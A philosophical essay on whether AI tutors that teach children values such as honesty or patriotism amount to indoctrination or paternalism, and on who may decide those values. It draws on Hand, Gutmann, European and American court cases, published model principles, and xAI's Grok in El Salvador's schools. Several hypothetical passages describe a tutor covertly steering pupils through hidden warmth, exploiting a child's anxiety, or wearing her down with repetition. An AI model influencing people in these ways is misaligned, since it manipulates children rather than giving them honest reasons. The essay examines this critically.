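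Hand argues that directive teaching of a justified standard is not indoctrination, because the teacher shows pupils a good reason for the standard and they accept it for that reason. He compares this teacher to a mathematics teacher who guides a class through a problem without telling them the answer. She isn't neutral about the answer, but the pupils still work it out.

By this reasoning, a tutor could use leading questions to help the twelve-year-old see that handing in a chatbot's essay is wrong, as long as the argument itself persuades her. Hand also thinks that presenting a settled question as an open one is misleading. This is awkward for people who want a tutor to teach only good thinking, because they would have to either let it treat cheating as an open question or admit that it takes a side.

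### Thieves, slaves and future people

John White, another philosopher of education, challenges the argument from cooperation by imagining a pupil who accepts that society needs a rule against stealing but points out that it won't collapse if he takes some sweets from the newsagent. John Tillson raises the same worry about people who break rules only when nobody will notice. The girl with the essay could likewise argue that one copied essay won't bring down her school.

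Hand replies that the argument gives people a reason to become the sort of person who doesn't steal. He doesn't expect a child at the sweet counter to think about the collapse of society. Her habits and her dislike of feeling guilty should stop her from stealing.

Someone might still decide to fake these habits and cheat when it is safe. Hand answers that this policy would fail if everyone adopted it, that people struggle to keep up the pretence with friends and family, and that most people care at least a little about those they would harm. The last point is the most convincing, but it is weaker in the case of the essay because the girl may think copying hurts nobody. A tutor would have to help her see how it affects the teacher who trusts her and the classmates who did their own work.

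Tillson also objects that a peaceful and productive society could keep slaves or abuse outsiders. Hobbs notes that some communities are toxic and ought not to survive. Hand (2019), in *In defence of rational moral education*, replies that no group can safely oppress others forever, and that people aren't so lacking in sympathy. This reply is too optimistic, because some slave societies lasted for centuries. His argument explains why members of a group need rules among themselves much better than it explains who should count as a member.

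Distant future generations are another hard case. Clayton and Stevens point out in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education* (2019) that these generations can't help or harm anyone alive today, so the need for cooperation gives nobody a reason to protect them. Hand replies that rules about recycling or flying already protect living people and their children, but he concedes that a rule that helped only distant generations would need some other argument.

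These objections show that the argument can't justify all of morality, but Hand never claimed it could. They do little to weaken the case for the rules that matter most for a school tutor, because every group needs its members to be mostly honest with one another.

### If peace is the aim, why not indoctrinate?

Clayton and Stevens also ask why someone who values moral rules because they keep the peace should object to indoctrination. If drilling children in the rules kept the peace more reliably than reasoning with them, the argument from cooperation would seem to support drilling. Thomas Hobbes, whose account of conflict Hand draws on, wanted the sovereign to decide which doctrines people could publish. Hand suggests that indoctrinated beliefs are unstable because children abandon them as adults, but Clayton and Stevens cite research on religion in which people raised in strict denominations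 were especially likely to keep their faith.

Hand has two replies. The first is that education aims to make people better at thinking, so a teacher who indoctrinates defeats her own purpose. The second is that indoctrination harms children by damaging their ability to think for themselves, so the rule against harm already forbids it. The second reply has merit, but it assumes that a child who can't question her beliefs is harmed even if she is cooperative and content. That assumption is plausible, but the need for peace doesn't establish it. People who defend AI tutors that teach honesty should therefore say plainly that they value independent thought as well as good behaviour.

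### Several reasons for one rule

A more direct objection applies Hand's third claim to his own theory. Many leading moral philosophers reject theories of this kind, so a tutor that taught his justification as correct would apparently be indoctrinating its pupils. Hand answers that a disagreement is reasonable, in his sense, only if the evidence and arguments support more than one conclusion. Clever people can disagree because some of them have made a mistake. Clayton and Stevens accept that this is his view, but say that he would then have to refute the main rival theories, which he hasn't done. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education*, by Zrudlo (2021), goes further and warns that a teacher who uses Hand's justification may indoctrinate pupils without meaning to.

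White justifies the same rules more simply, on the grounds that breaking them hurts people. In his example, three-year-old Jason pushes his little sister over, and their mother tells him he has hurt her and should give her a cuddle. Hand objects that White never spells out the argument, and that sympathy is too patchy for morality to rely on it alone.

Prendergast (2025), in *On Justification in Moral Education*, defends White by comparing moral education with other subjects. Philosophers disagree about whether numbers exist independently of people, but a teacher can give a child good reasons to believe that seven is prime without settling the matter. Similarly, she can tell Jason that pushing hurts his sister without explaining why suffering matters. Almost everyone accepts that reason, including people whose moral theories conflict. Prendergast also worries that Hand's argument, taught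 alone, would introduce children to morality through fear of a war of all against all, and would teach both reasons instead.

This seems the best way to repair Hand's theory, and he leaves room for it by allowing that other sound arguments may support the same rules. It also suits a tutor, who can give the girl several reasons not to copy without her having to decide which is most basic: her teacher would believe something untrue, her classmates did their own work, and nobody could trust marks if everyone copied.

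*Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (Sowey and Lockrobin, 2020) argues that teachers should direct pupils less because there can be many reasons for the same moral judgement. It lists nine reasons why lying might be wrong, including that lying corrupts the liar and denies the other person a free, informed decision. If a teacher steers pupils towards one official reason, they may miss the one that would have moved them. This is an objection to steering pupils towards a particular reason, but a tutor can still aim to persuade them that lying is generally wrong and let them judge which reasons are strongest.

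Tillson would rely more on the child's own moral sense. In *The Problem of Rational Moral Enlistment* (2017), he rejects both Hand's and White's answers. According to Hand, Tillson proposes that teachers help children adjust their judgements and principles until they fit together. Hand replies that a child with badly mistaken views could make them perfectly consistent. A Socratic tutor that checks only for consistency has the same weakness.

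### Clear rules and unclear cases

Even people who accept a rule can disagree about what it covers. Sowey and Lockrobin describe an American history class discussing a formerly enslaved man who took his master's horse. One pupil called this justified stealing. Another thought the man saw the horse as pay for thirty years of work, in which case he hadn't stolen anything. If the teacher had set out to show that stealing is wrong, the class might have missed the possibility that stealing is sometimes right.

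Hand accepts that children need practice with hard cases, but thinks that most cases are easy and that disputes about applying a rule are less serious than disputes about whether to have it. That view seems fair if the girl hands in a chatbot's essay as her own. It is less clear whether she would be cheating if the chatbot had suggested her structure or rewritten two awkward sentences. A tutor could argue firmly against deceiving her teacher but treat whether such help is cheating as an open question, unless the school has a rule about it.

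Sowey and Lockrobin also doubt that teachers can sort standards reliably, because people tend to find arguments for what they already believe and a teacher in her classroom has no colleague to correct her. In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand denies that every standard is controversial or that sorting them is too demanding for teachers. Another commentary, *The role of directive moral teaching* (2020), draws on experience of writing a primary school ethics curriculum for New South Wales to support him, and argues for even more direction.

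Borderline cases can be difficult to sort. Tillson thinks the case against eating meat is decisive, while Hand considers the question open. Hand also lists smacking children as controversial, but another critic, Doret de Ruyter, believes research has shown that smacking doesn't teach children to accept moral rules. Hand considers the same research mixed, but says he could move the standard on smacking to another category without giving up his theory. An AI tutor's makers could likewise change its list as the evidence changed, but until they did, a mistake in the list would reach all of the tutor's pupils.

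### What counts as indoctrination

Hand's definition of indoctrination, used so far, is one of several that philosophers have proposed. Ranalli, in *Indoctrination* (2022), groups theories of indoctrination by whether they define it by what someone teaches, how they teach it or what results. White adds a fourth possibility, the teacher's intention.

Content-based theories define indoctrination as teaching an ideology, a connected set of values and rigid beliefs about how the world is or should be. This would explain why people worry about lessons in Marxism but not algebra. But liberal democracy is also an ideology in this sense, and most people don't think a civics teacher who defends it is indoctrinating anyone. Proponents could count only the teaching of false or unjustified ideologies as indoctrination, but then they would have to decide which ideologies those are.

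According to a method theory of indoctrination, a teacher indoctrinates when she gets pupils to believe something without letting them assess it rationally, for instance by punishing questions. The theory faces two difficulties. Skilled indoctrinators teach plenty of arguments, including ready-made answers to objections. Teachers also sometimes have to bypass reason for a good purpose, since pupils must accept some rules of reasoning before they can assess anything.

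White thinks that a teacher indoctrinates when she tries to prevent pupils from reflecting on a belief. She might keep them away from sceptics, control what they see online or surround herself with "an aura of infallibility". Hand looks at the result instead, and thinks a pupil has been indoctrinated if she ends up holding a belief for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence or argument, whatever anyone intended. Ranalli describes a similar theory in which the result is dogmatism, the habit of ignoring relevant challenges. But not all dogmatism seems bad. For example, it seems fine for a child to refuse to take flat-earth theories seriously.

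Suppose a company trains its AI tutor to sound certain because pupils prefer it, and they gradually stop questioning what it tells them about right and wrong. White would not call this indoctrination, because nobody meant to stop them thinking, but Hand would say that they may well have been indoctrinated. Hand's view is more useful here because outsiders can test pupils' beliefs more easily than they can find out what a company intended.

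The result alone can't define indoctrination, because a stubborn pupil may become dogmatic after a fair lesson. The most workable definition combines method and result. A tutor indoctrinates if it bypasses a pupil's reason and leaves her with a belief that evidence no longer affects.

A school could check whether a learner understands the reason behind a value by changing the facts of a case. Suppose a twelve-year-old has learned that handing in a chatbot's essay is dishonest because it deceives her teacher. Her teacher then asks the class to bring in chatbot essays to find the mistakes in them. She has understood the reason if she sees that this deceives nobody, but if she insists that it is still dishonest and can't say why, she has probably learned only a slogan.

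### Mill's exception for children

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not merely for her own good. He exempted children from this rule, since they still need others to look after them.

The exemption doesn't let adults shape a child's mind however they like. Mill wanted the state to examine children regularly, but said exams on religion and politics should cover only which opinions people hold and on what grounds. He would have tested whether a pupil knew the arguments for monarchy without grading her on whether she was a monarchist. This is close to Hand's nondirective teaching. Feinberg's idea of an open future sets a further limit, because it concerns choices the child will make as an adult.

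Whether a tutor's teaching is paternalistic depends largely on whom it is meant to protect. A tutor that won't write a pupil's essay is partly protecting her teacher and classmates, and to that extent it isn't paternalistic. A tutor that tries to make her curious does so mainly for her benefit. The charge of paternalism therefore applies more to teaching curiosity than to teaching honesty, even though parents object less to curiosity than to moral teaching.

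Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that aren't fully voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides fully voluntary choices. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows the danger and wants to cross anyway, stopping him is hard paternalism.

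A tutor that suggests an exhausted twelve-year-old sleep before deciding whether to copy acts much like the passer-by. Most interference with young children counts as soft paternalism, because they can't yet fully understand what they are choosing. This becomes less true as they grow up. A seventeen-year-old may have decided, after some thought, that she wants only to pass mathematics and spend her time on music. If her tutor keeps trying to make her love mathematics, it overrides a choice that is largely her own.

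### Thanking the tutor later

Adults often defend paternalism towards children by saying that the children will be grateful one day. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent" and described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise. A woman who hated piano practice at nine may be glad at thirty that her parents insisted.

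A learner's later consent is weaker evidence that a tutor was right to shape his values if he judges by those same values. A tutor that made a boy intensely patriotic might earn his thanks at thirty, but he would be thanking it because he was patriotic. If later consent were enough to justify shaping, the most thorough indoctrination would be the easiest to justify.

One test of whether a tutor should instill a trait is whether the learner would approve as an adult. His approval would mean more if he knew how the tutor had influenced him and had heard from people who grew up without it. Honesty would probably pass, since even habitual liars seldom wish their parents had taught them to lie more. People would disagree about patriotism, and their answers would depend heavily on how they grew up. Nobody can carry out the test while the learner is still a child, so a designer who relies on it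 is guessing, and has more reason to be cautious the harder the trait is to undo.

### Adults who use the same tutor

Mill's exemption for children doesn't cover a forty-year-old learning Spanish. She can choose a tutor that holds back answers to make her more persistent, just as she can hire a strict personal trainer. This isn't paternalism, because she has agreed to it. It becomes paternalism if the company does this for her own good without telling her, or won't let her turn it off.

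Not every limit on an adult learner is paternalistic. A tutor may refuse to complete a nursing student's assessed work because her future patients need a nurse who knows the material. The company providing the tutor may also have its own reasons to refuse. But an adult who wants to learn a language can reasonably object to a tutor that keeps trying to improve her character.

Consent doesn't remove the danger of indoctrination. An adult may sign up for ethics lessons and still lose the ability to question what they teach. Her age mostly affects who may decide what she learns, but the tutor still has to persuade her by giving reasons.

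### Nudges and praise

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as something that changes what people are likely to choose without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A tutor nudges pupils when it offers a hint first and puts the full solution behind a second button.

Whether a nudge indoctrinates depends on how it affects beliefs. The hint button may only change what a pupil clicks. Clayton and Stevens count nudging among the non-rational ways to instil a belief, and it can work that way. If a tutor always lists the patriotic answer first and makes the others tedious to find, pupils may come to accept that answer without considering any argument for it.

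Praise is harder to classify because every teacher uses it and few say what they are trying to achieve with it. Hand lists rewarding good behaviour, along with instructions, punishment and example, among the main ways to build moral habits. He separates this "moral formation" from "moral inquiry", the study of reasons, and applies his ban on indoctrination to beliefs. Clayton and Stevens ask why adults may shape a child's feelings and habits without giving her reasons if they may not shape her beliefs that way.

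Hand (2020), in *Defining morality, applying standards and shaping attitudes*, sets conditions that partly answer this objection. Adults should train children only in standards that have a sound justification, and should explain that justification as soon as the child can understand it. A parent may therefore praise a three-year-old for telling the truth without explaining why honesty matters. A twelve-year-old can follow the reasons, so a tutor that praises her honesty should also be willing to give them.

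Some praise shows a pupil what the tutor values and why, such as "You marked which dates you guessed, so I know which ones to check." A tutor that was slightly warmer whenever she mentioned a well-paid career, without telling her, would be doing something quite different. A rough test is whether the praise would still work if the tutor explained its purpose. The praise for marking guesses probably would, but a pupil who learned about the extra warmth might feel manipulated.

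The most respectful methods of teaching character may be the least effective, which is a problem for defenders of the practice. Sowey and Lockrobin cite research in which moral reasoning had little influence on children's kindness and helpfulness compared with warmth, encouragement and good relationships, and studies in which professional ethicists behaved no better than other academics. If reasons alone seldom change behaviour, a company that wants results will be tempted to rely on warmth and praise. Combining praise with reasons is legitimate on Hand's theory, but the company would have to check that pupils had understood the reasons as well as changed their behaviour.

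### Five values compared

The two complaints don't apply equally to every value:

| Value | Indoctrination | Paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Low risk if the tutor gives reasons and leaves hard cases open | Mostly doesn't apply, because lying and cheating wrong other people |
| Curiosity | Low risk for "questions help you learn", higher for "a questioning life is best" | Applies, and becomes harder to justify with age |
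| Responsibility | Low risk for keeping promises, higher for obedience or self-reliance | Applies to managing one's own work, but not to duties to others |
| Patriotism | High risk if the tutor teaches it as a duty | Often doesn't apply, because the aim is to benefit the country |
| A contested political view | High risk if the tutor aims to persuade | Usually doesn't apply, because the aim is to win support |

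Of these values, honesty is the easiest to justify teaching, because the case for it is strong, nearly everyone accepts it and pupils can understand it early. Curiosity isn't a moral standard in Hand's sense, since hardly anyone wants to punish people for being incurious. But Hand allows teachers to cultivate courage and patience, because people's lives go better when they can manage fear and frustration. A similar argument would justify cultivating the curiosity that pupils need for schoolwork, but it wouldn't show that everyone should be curious about everything, or that a child should question her religion.

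Whether a tutor may teach responsibility depends on what the word means. A pupil who has promised to write half of a group presentation owes it to her partner, so a tutor may argue that she should do it. But some adults also use "responsibility" to mean doing as one is told, and others use it to mean never relying on help. Both ideals are contested, and a tutor that taught either as responsibility would be taking a side without saying so.

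Trying to persuade a pupil to be patriotic or to adopt a political view fails the first test. Such persuasion often isn't paternalistic, but that doesn't make it more acceptable, because a paternalist at least aims at the child's good, whereas someone who shapes a child to strengthen a country or a party is using her. A tutor can still teach the arguments about whether people owe their country loyalty, and a pupil may become a patriot after hearing them.

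### When the teacher is software

Indoctrination and unjustified paternalism are objectionable in the same way whether the teacher is a person or software. But software changes how easily either can happen and how likely anyone is to notice.

Hand's theory allows a teacher to know the answer while the question still feels open to her pupils. They can often guess what she thinks, though, and may give her questions less weight as a result. A chatbot may give them fewer clues. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements, adults rated a chatbot that was steering them as no less likeable or convincing than one that wasn't. An AI tutor that is trying to persuade pupils to value honesty therefore has more reason than a teacher to tell them so.

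Tailoring a lesson to a pupil can help or harm her. If she cares about football, the tutor might use the example of a bribed referee to explain why cheating is wrong, which gives her a good reason in a form she can understand. But the tutor could also learn that she is anxious about being liked and suggest that honest girls have more friends. She might then adopt honesty as a standard out of anxiety rather than because she understands the reasons for it.

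A tutor's patience can also help or harm a child. She can ask "why?" thirty times without annoying the tutor, which is an advantage over most adults. But the tutor can also raise the same subject every evening for a year, and she may eventually agree because she is tired of arguing. A teacher would usually have given up or moved on. Repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger, so a tutor that has given its reasons and heard her disagree should normally drop the subject.

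The final difference is that a child will find it hard to argue with an AI tutor. Sowey and Lockrobin warn that pupils may accept a teacher's conclusion because of her status, even when she has given a good argument for it. A tutor that is nearly always right about fractions can gain the same kind of authority, and it can answer any objection within seconds. In a class, a friend might take the pupil's side or think of a better objection. A pupil alone with the tutor may conclude that she is wrong just because she can't think of a reply.

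Some children will find it easier to contradict software, because it won't be hurt or think less of them. The tutor can also make disagreement easier by giving the best argument against its own view, even when it is defending honesty. It could ask the girl whether she would lie to protect a friend from a bully, and admit that she has a point if she says yes.

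## Who may decide which values a tutor teaches

Parents, governments, teachers, technology companies and learners all have some claim to choose which values a tutor teaches. Even if a tutor gave a girl good reasons for honesty, welcomed her objections and dropped the subject when she disagreed, her parents might still want to know who had decided that it should teach her about honesty.

### Gutmann's division of authority

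The American political theorist Amy Gutmann gave the best-known account of how to divide this authority in *Democratic Education* (1987). She first rejects three views that each give all of it to a single party.

Plato gave the state authority over which values children are taught, because he assumed that wise rulers know what a good life is. Gutmann answers that even rulers who were right about this should not override citizens who want to pass on a different view. Locke left moral education largely to parents. But children are future citizens as well as members of families, and some parents would teach them to despise people of another religion or race. Gutmann also rejects the idea, which she associates with Mill, that educators should be neutral and keep as many ways of life open to a child as they can. She thinks no education can be neutral in that way, and that citizens may reasonably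 want schools to cultivate good character too.

Gutmann argues that parents, citizens and professional educators should share authority over which values are taught. Parents pass on their values at home, citizens settle much of what schools teach through elections and school boards, and teachers use their own judgement in class. Gutmann accepts that citizens may choose badly, because people can have the right to make a decision even when they get it wrong.

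Gutmann sets two limits. Under "nonrepression", nobody may use education to stop children thinking rationally about rival ideas of a good life and a good society. Under "nondiscrimination", nobody may deny any child an education that prepares her to take part in politics. A town could therefore vote for a tutor that encouraged pupils to love their country, provided it didn't hide the arguments against patriotism. Hand allows less, but he is asking which standards teachers may argue for, while Gutmann is asking who gets to choose when people can't agree.

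The political theorist William Galston objected that Gutmann asks too much of religious families. He argued that a democracy needs citizens who can judge politicians, but has no right to make children question the way of life they grew up in. Gutmann replied that schools can hardly teach children to judge politicians without also teaching them to question their upbringing. She is probably right about the skills, since a student who can spot a bad argument in a manifesto can spot one in a sermon. But a tutor can teach those skills and still let students decide whether to apply them to their religion.

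Gutmann's list of who may decide which values are taught doesn't include companies. In 1987 a textbook publisher sold schools a finished book, which a school board could read before buying and which stayed the same all year. The company behind an AI tutor can change what the tutor tells every pupil from one day to the next.

### Parents and the courts

Parents usually know their child best, and they have to live with the consequences of her upbringing. For many, raising a child in their faith is part of practising it. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that parents' authority comes from the value of a close, loving relationship, which parent and child both need. Parents must be free to take a daughter to church or tell her why they don't eat meat, because they could hardly be close to her while hiding what they believe. This argument supports a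 right to teach values at home better than it supports a right to control what schools or other people teach her.

Courts have given parents a partial veto. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), three couples objected to compulsory sex education. Denmark taught it as part of other subjects, so they couldn't withdraw their children as they could from a separate lesson. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them. It held that states may teach material that touches on religion or philosophy, because schools could hardly function if parents could object whenever it came up. But it also held that a state must convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not aim to indoctrinate.

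Norway failed that test in *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007), by nine votes to eight. Its schools had a compulsory subject covering Christianity, other religions and philosophy. Humanist parents wanted their children fully exempted, but Norway offered only a partial exemption. The Court found that the subject favoured Christianity in both the amount and the kind of teaching, and that the exemption didn't make up for this. Parents had to follow the lesson plans closely enough to know when to object, and had to give reasons, which could mean revealing their private beliefs. Even then, a school might only excuse the child from joining in a prayer, not from watching it.

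The US Supreme Court went further in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary English lessons. The school board at first let parents withdraw their children, then stopped, partly because so many had asked. The justices sided six to three with a group of religious parents. While the case continued, the board had to notify these parents before using the books and excuse their children. The majority stressed that the children were young, that the books presented a view of marriage as something to celebrate, and that the board had suggested answers for teachers to give pupils who disagreed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that meeting unfamiliar ideas is part of public schooling, and that schools can't give notice of everything that might offend some religion.

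The American ruling covers religious objections, while the European Convention also protects parents' secular convictions. Neither helps a parent much against a company whose chatbot her son uses at home, because both mainly govern public authorities.

### Opting out of a conversation

Schools can follow the order in *Mahmoud* to notify parents in advance because teachers plan which books they will read to a class. A school can't notify parents before a child unexpectedly asks an AI tutor whether two men can marry.

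In an earlier American case, *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), Christian families in Tennessee objected to an entire series of school readers whose stories repeatedly included ideas they rejected, such as telepathy and unconventional roles for women. A trial judge let the children learn reading at home. An appeals court reversed, holding that a school doesn't burden anyone's religion by exposing pupils to ideas, as long as it doesn't make them affirm those ideas. Schools can rely on that reasoning much less after *Mahmoud*.

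The simplest opt-out is to let a family refuse the tutor altogether. That respects the parents, but the child loses the tutor's help with algebra unless the school offers something equally good. A school that bought the tutor to save teachers' time may have nothing else to offer.

A school could instead block topics. If the boy asked about marriage, the tutor would suggest that he ask his parents or his teacher. This would work for some questions, but a pupil studying the Crusades can't avoid religion. The school and the company would also learn much about the family's beliefs from the list of blocked topics, which is close to the intrusion that troubled the judges in *Folgerø*. Blocking topics also wouldn't change the tutor's manner, so parents who think that children should accept correction from adults without being asked "What do you think?" would have to refuse the whole product.

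Opt-outs become much easier if designers keep deliberate moral teaching separate from everything else. A tutor might discuss honesty twice a term, on dates parents know in advance, and otherwise stick to fractions and the school's rules. Parents could then withdraw their daughter from those discussions without withdrawing her from math. The separation might not make the moral teaching much less effective, since in the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, one open conversation persuaded adults far more than scattered remarks did. The tutor could not argue for honesty when the girl is about to copy her essay, but it could still remind her of the rule against copying. No family should be able to opt out of this reminder, because the rule also protects her classmates.

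### Governments and teachers

A government has to think about how future citizens will treat one another, and about children whose parents neglect or mistreat them. International law recognises this role. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989). Under Article 29, education should develop a child's personality and talents and prepare her for "responsible life in a free society". It should also teach her respect for human rights, the natural environment, her parents, her own culture, the values of the country where she lives, and other civilisations.

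Almost any government could use that list to justify its programme. A ministry that wants a patriotic tutor can cite national values, and a parent who objects can cite respect for parents or a free society. The Article is more useful for ruling values out. A tutor that taught contempt for other civilisations, or for a child's home language, would plainly breach it.

Governments also have an interest in what children think of them, and American law limits how far they can act on it. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools can't force pupils to salute the flag. By the same reasoning, a public school's tutor could explain why many people honour the flag, but it couldn't require pupils to profess loyalty before they moved on to the next exercise.

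Teachers have a different kind of claim. They know how to explain a moral question to a ten-year-old, and they can see that a class has been unkind to someone this week. Gutmann also relies on them to protect pupils' freedom to think when a majority of parents or politicians would restrict it. But nobody elected them, and a child has little choice about which teacher she gets. A teacher should be able to set the tutor's rules on cheating for her class, for instance by letting it suggest a structure for an essay but not write any sentences. She shouldn't be able to use it to promote her views on abortion.

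A teacher also has little real authority if she can't see or change what the tutor does. If she thinks it praises her pupils too much, she needs a setting to adjust that, or someone at the company who will answer her.

### What companies have written down

The companies that train general models have a weaker claim than the others to decide which values a tutor teaches. But most pupils who use AI for schoolwork use a general chatbot, and somebody has to decide how it behaves before any school or parent is involved. A company may also refuse to let its product do things it considers wrong. However, it chooses for children who aren't really its customers, and it earns more if they keep using its product.

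Some companies publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic, for example, issued a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to appeal to their emotions or interests only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Asking whether praise would still work once the tutor explained its purpose is a similar test. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default keep its opinions to itself, partly because one model talking to so many people could sway a whole society. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, so a tutor's maker also has a good deal of influence.

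These rules don't make Claude neutral about values, and Anthropic doesn't claim they do. Claude isn't supposed to tell even white lies, such as saying that one loves a disappointing present. Many parents teach their children to tell that lie. A child who asked a tutor built on Claude for help with a thank-you letter might therefore encounter a stricter standard of honesty than she learned at home, though nobody set out to teach it to her.

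OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It counts selective emphasis and refusing to discuss a controversial subject as possible forms of steering. This would rule out a chatbot that served its own aim by asking searching questions only of pupils who wanted to cheat. It is less clear how the rule applies when a school openly asks for a tutor that argues for honesty, because that agenda belongs to the school.

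In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its models should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to turn to people they trust offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what to expect. Few parents would object to any of these principles, but it was the company that chose to rank safety above a teenager's freedom to explore.

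Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. That ranking alone doesn't determine which human a tutor should obey when a mother, a school and a fourteen-year-old want different things.

Writing these principles down is better than leaving them unstated, because outsiders can then argue with them. In 2025 OpenAI also asked about a thousand people in various countries how its models should behave, and changed parts of the Model Spec as a result. But the company decided which suggestions to accept, and it can rewrite the document whenever it likes. Parents who dislike a school board's choice can vote its members out, but they have no such power over OpenAI.

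### The learner's own claim

The learner has a claim that nobody else can make to a say in which values a tutor teaches, because she will have to live with them. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises this claim by requiring adults to give a child's views "due weight" according to her age and maturity. Article 14 protects her freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and gives parents a guiding role that changes as her capacities develop.

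A learner's claim to decide which values her tutor teaches is weak at six and very strong at seventeen. A six-year-old who wants a tutor that never mentions mistakes doesn't yet know what she would lose. But she can still ask why the tutor keeps telling her to try again, and someone should be able to give her an answer she understands.

### El Salvador

Some governments have begun to put the same AI tutor into every school. In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years and teach over a million pupils (xAI, 2025). The company promised "curriculum-aligned" tutoring, developed jointly with the government, but did not say which values Grok would teach.

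Both partners had views on which values schools should teach. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) reports that President Nayib Bukele has pushed through new school rules on discipline and courtesy and a ban on inclusive language, meaning gender-neutral forms of Spanish. Musk reposted a comment that the deal "unlocks non-woke educational tools for our kids", according to The Mainstream (2025). Neither report mentions Grok being instructed to teach courtesy or avoid gender-neutral words, but a tutor that followed the school system's curriculum would presumably have to observe the ban too.

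The government would also get whatever leanings Grok already had. Earlier in 2025, Newsday notes, xAI had to take down posts in which Grok appeared to praise Hitler. AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI Launch First Nationwide AI Powered Education System* seems to reproduce a longer version of the announcement, which promises "governance, auditing, and safety frameworks". The company and the government would write these themselves. María Elena Enríquez, of the Universidad Centroamericana José Simeón Cañas in El Salvador, wrote an essay on the plan, *La IA en la educación salvadoreña* (Enríquez, 2026), whose subtitle contrasts the promise of modernisation with "strategic silences".

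In September 2026 El Salvador announced the results of tests that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had given in June to 1,198 pupils from 171 pilot schools. The tests were a version of PISA for individual schools, and the pupils' results matched the averages of Germany and Sweden, according to El Salvador in English's *Bukele* (2026). Many people will have credited Grok, because on 30 August Musk had posted "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador" and Bukele had replied that great news about this would follow within a week, as reported in Martínez's *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026).

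It is unclear how many of these pupils, if any, used Grok. The reform had its own virtual tutors before xAI arrived. It is backed by the World Bank and started with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). The pupils who took the test came from schools in the government's Educational Modernisation Project, according to Rodas's *Alumnos salvadoreños destacan en prueba PISA aplicada a 171 escuelas* (2026). They took it only about six months after xAI's announcement. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as partners in developing the AI tools, but does not specify which of them supplied the pilot schools.

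That uncertainty makes it hard to explain the high scores, and Bukele himself says the AI tutors can't take all the credit. It is a bigger problem for parents, because a mother who wants to know what her son's tutor praises, or what it tells him about politics, first has to find out whose tutor it is.

The World Bank also has some influence. In March 2026 it approved a US$501 million loan for a programme covering grades 2 to 11, which it will pay out as the country improves learning, uses technology more effectively and strengthens its institutions (World Bank, 2026). These terms give the government a strong reason to raise reading and mathematics scores, but no similar reason to find out whether the tutors make children more obedient or less curious.

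Consent is also getting weaker as the programme grows. *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (Diario La Página, 2026) reports that the government chose the pilot schools partly because their communities were willing to take part. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that the programme had reached more than 1,000 schools by September and that Bukele wanted it in every public school within 18 months. A programme that covers every school will include communities that would have refused.

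Under Gutmann's theory, an elected and very popular president may well be entitled to have pupils learn courtesy, and a tutor could help by being polite and explaining why politeness matters. Nonrepression is the harder condition to meet. A good test would be how the tutor answers a fifteen-year-old who asks about Bukele's campaign against the gangs. The campaign has cut violence and made him popular, but human rights groups say it has put thousands of innocent people in prison. The tutor would fail if it mentioned only the campaign's successes or only the accusations against it.

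### China

In China, the government chooses values that AI companies must follow. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public to uphold the "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system.

China's twelve core socialist values include honesty, friendliness, equality and justice as well as patriotism. A Chinese tutor that argued for honesty would be doing what many Western character educators want, so the list itself is not the main problem.

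The rules also make it hard for Chinese developers to take the restrained position and keep a tutor out of politics. Under technical requirements from 2024, companies had to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The first risk to test for was violation of the core socialist values. Companies also had to show that their models rarely refused legitimate questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a chatbot that answered every such question with "ask your teacher" would fail.

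In guidelines of May 2025, the Ministry of Education also told primary schools not to let pupils use open-ended generative AI on their own, though teachers may use it with them in class. Older pupils get more freedom in stages, schools are to use only approved tools, and pupils may not hand in AI-generated text as their own work. Much of this would please cautious parents in any country. Having a teacher present probably limits generative AI's influence on the youngest children more than any rule about content does.

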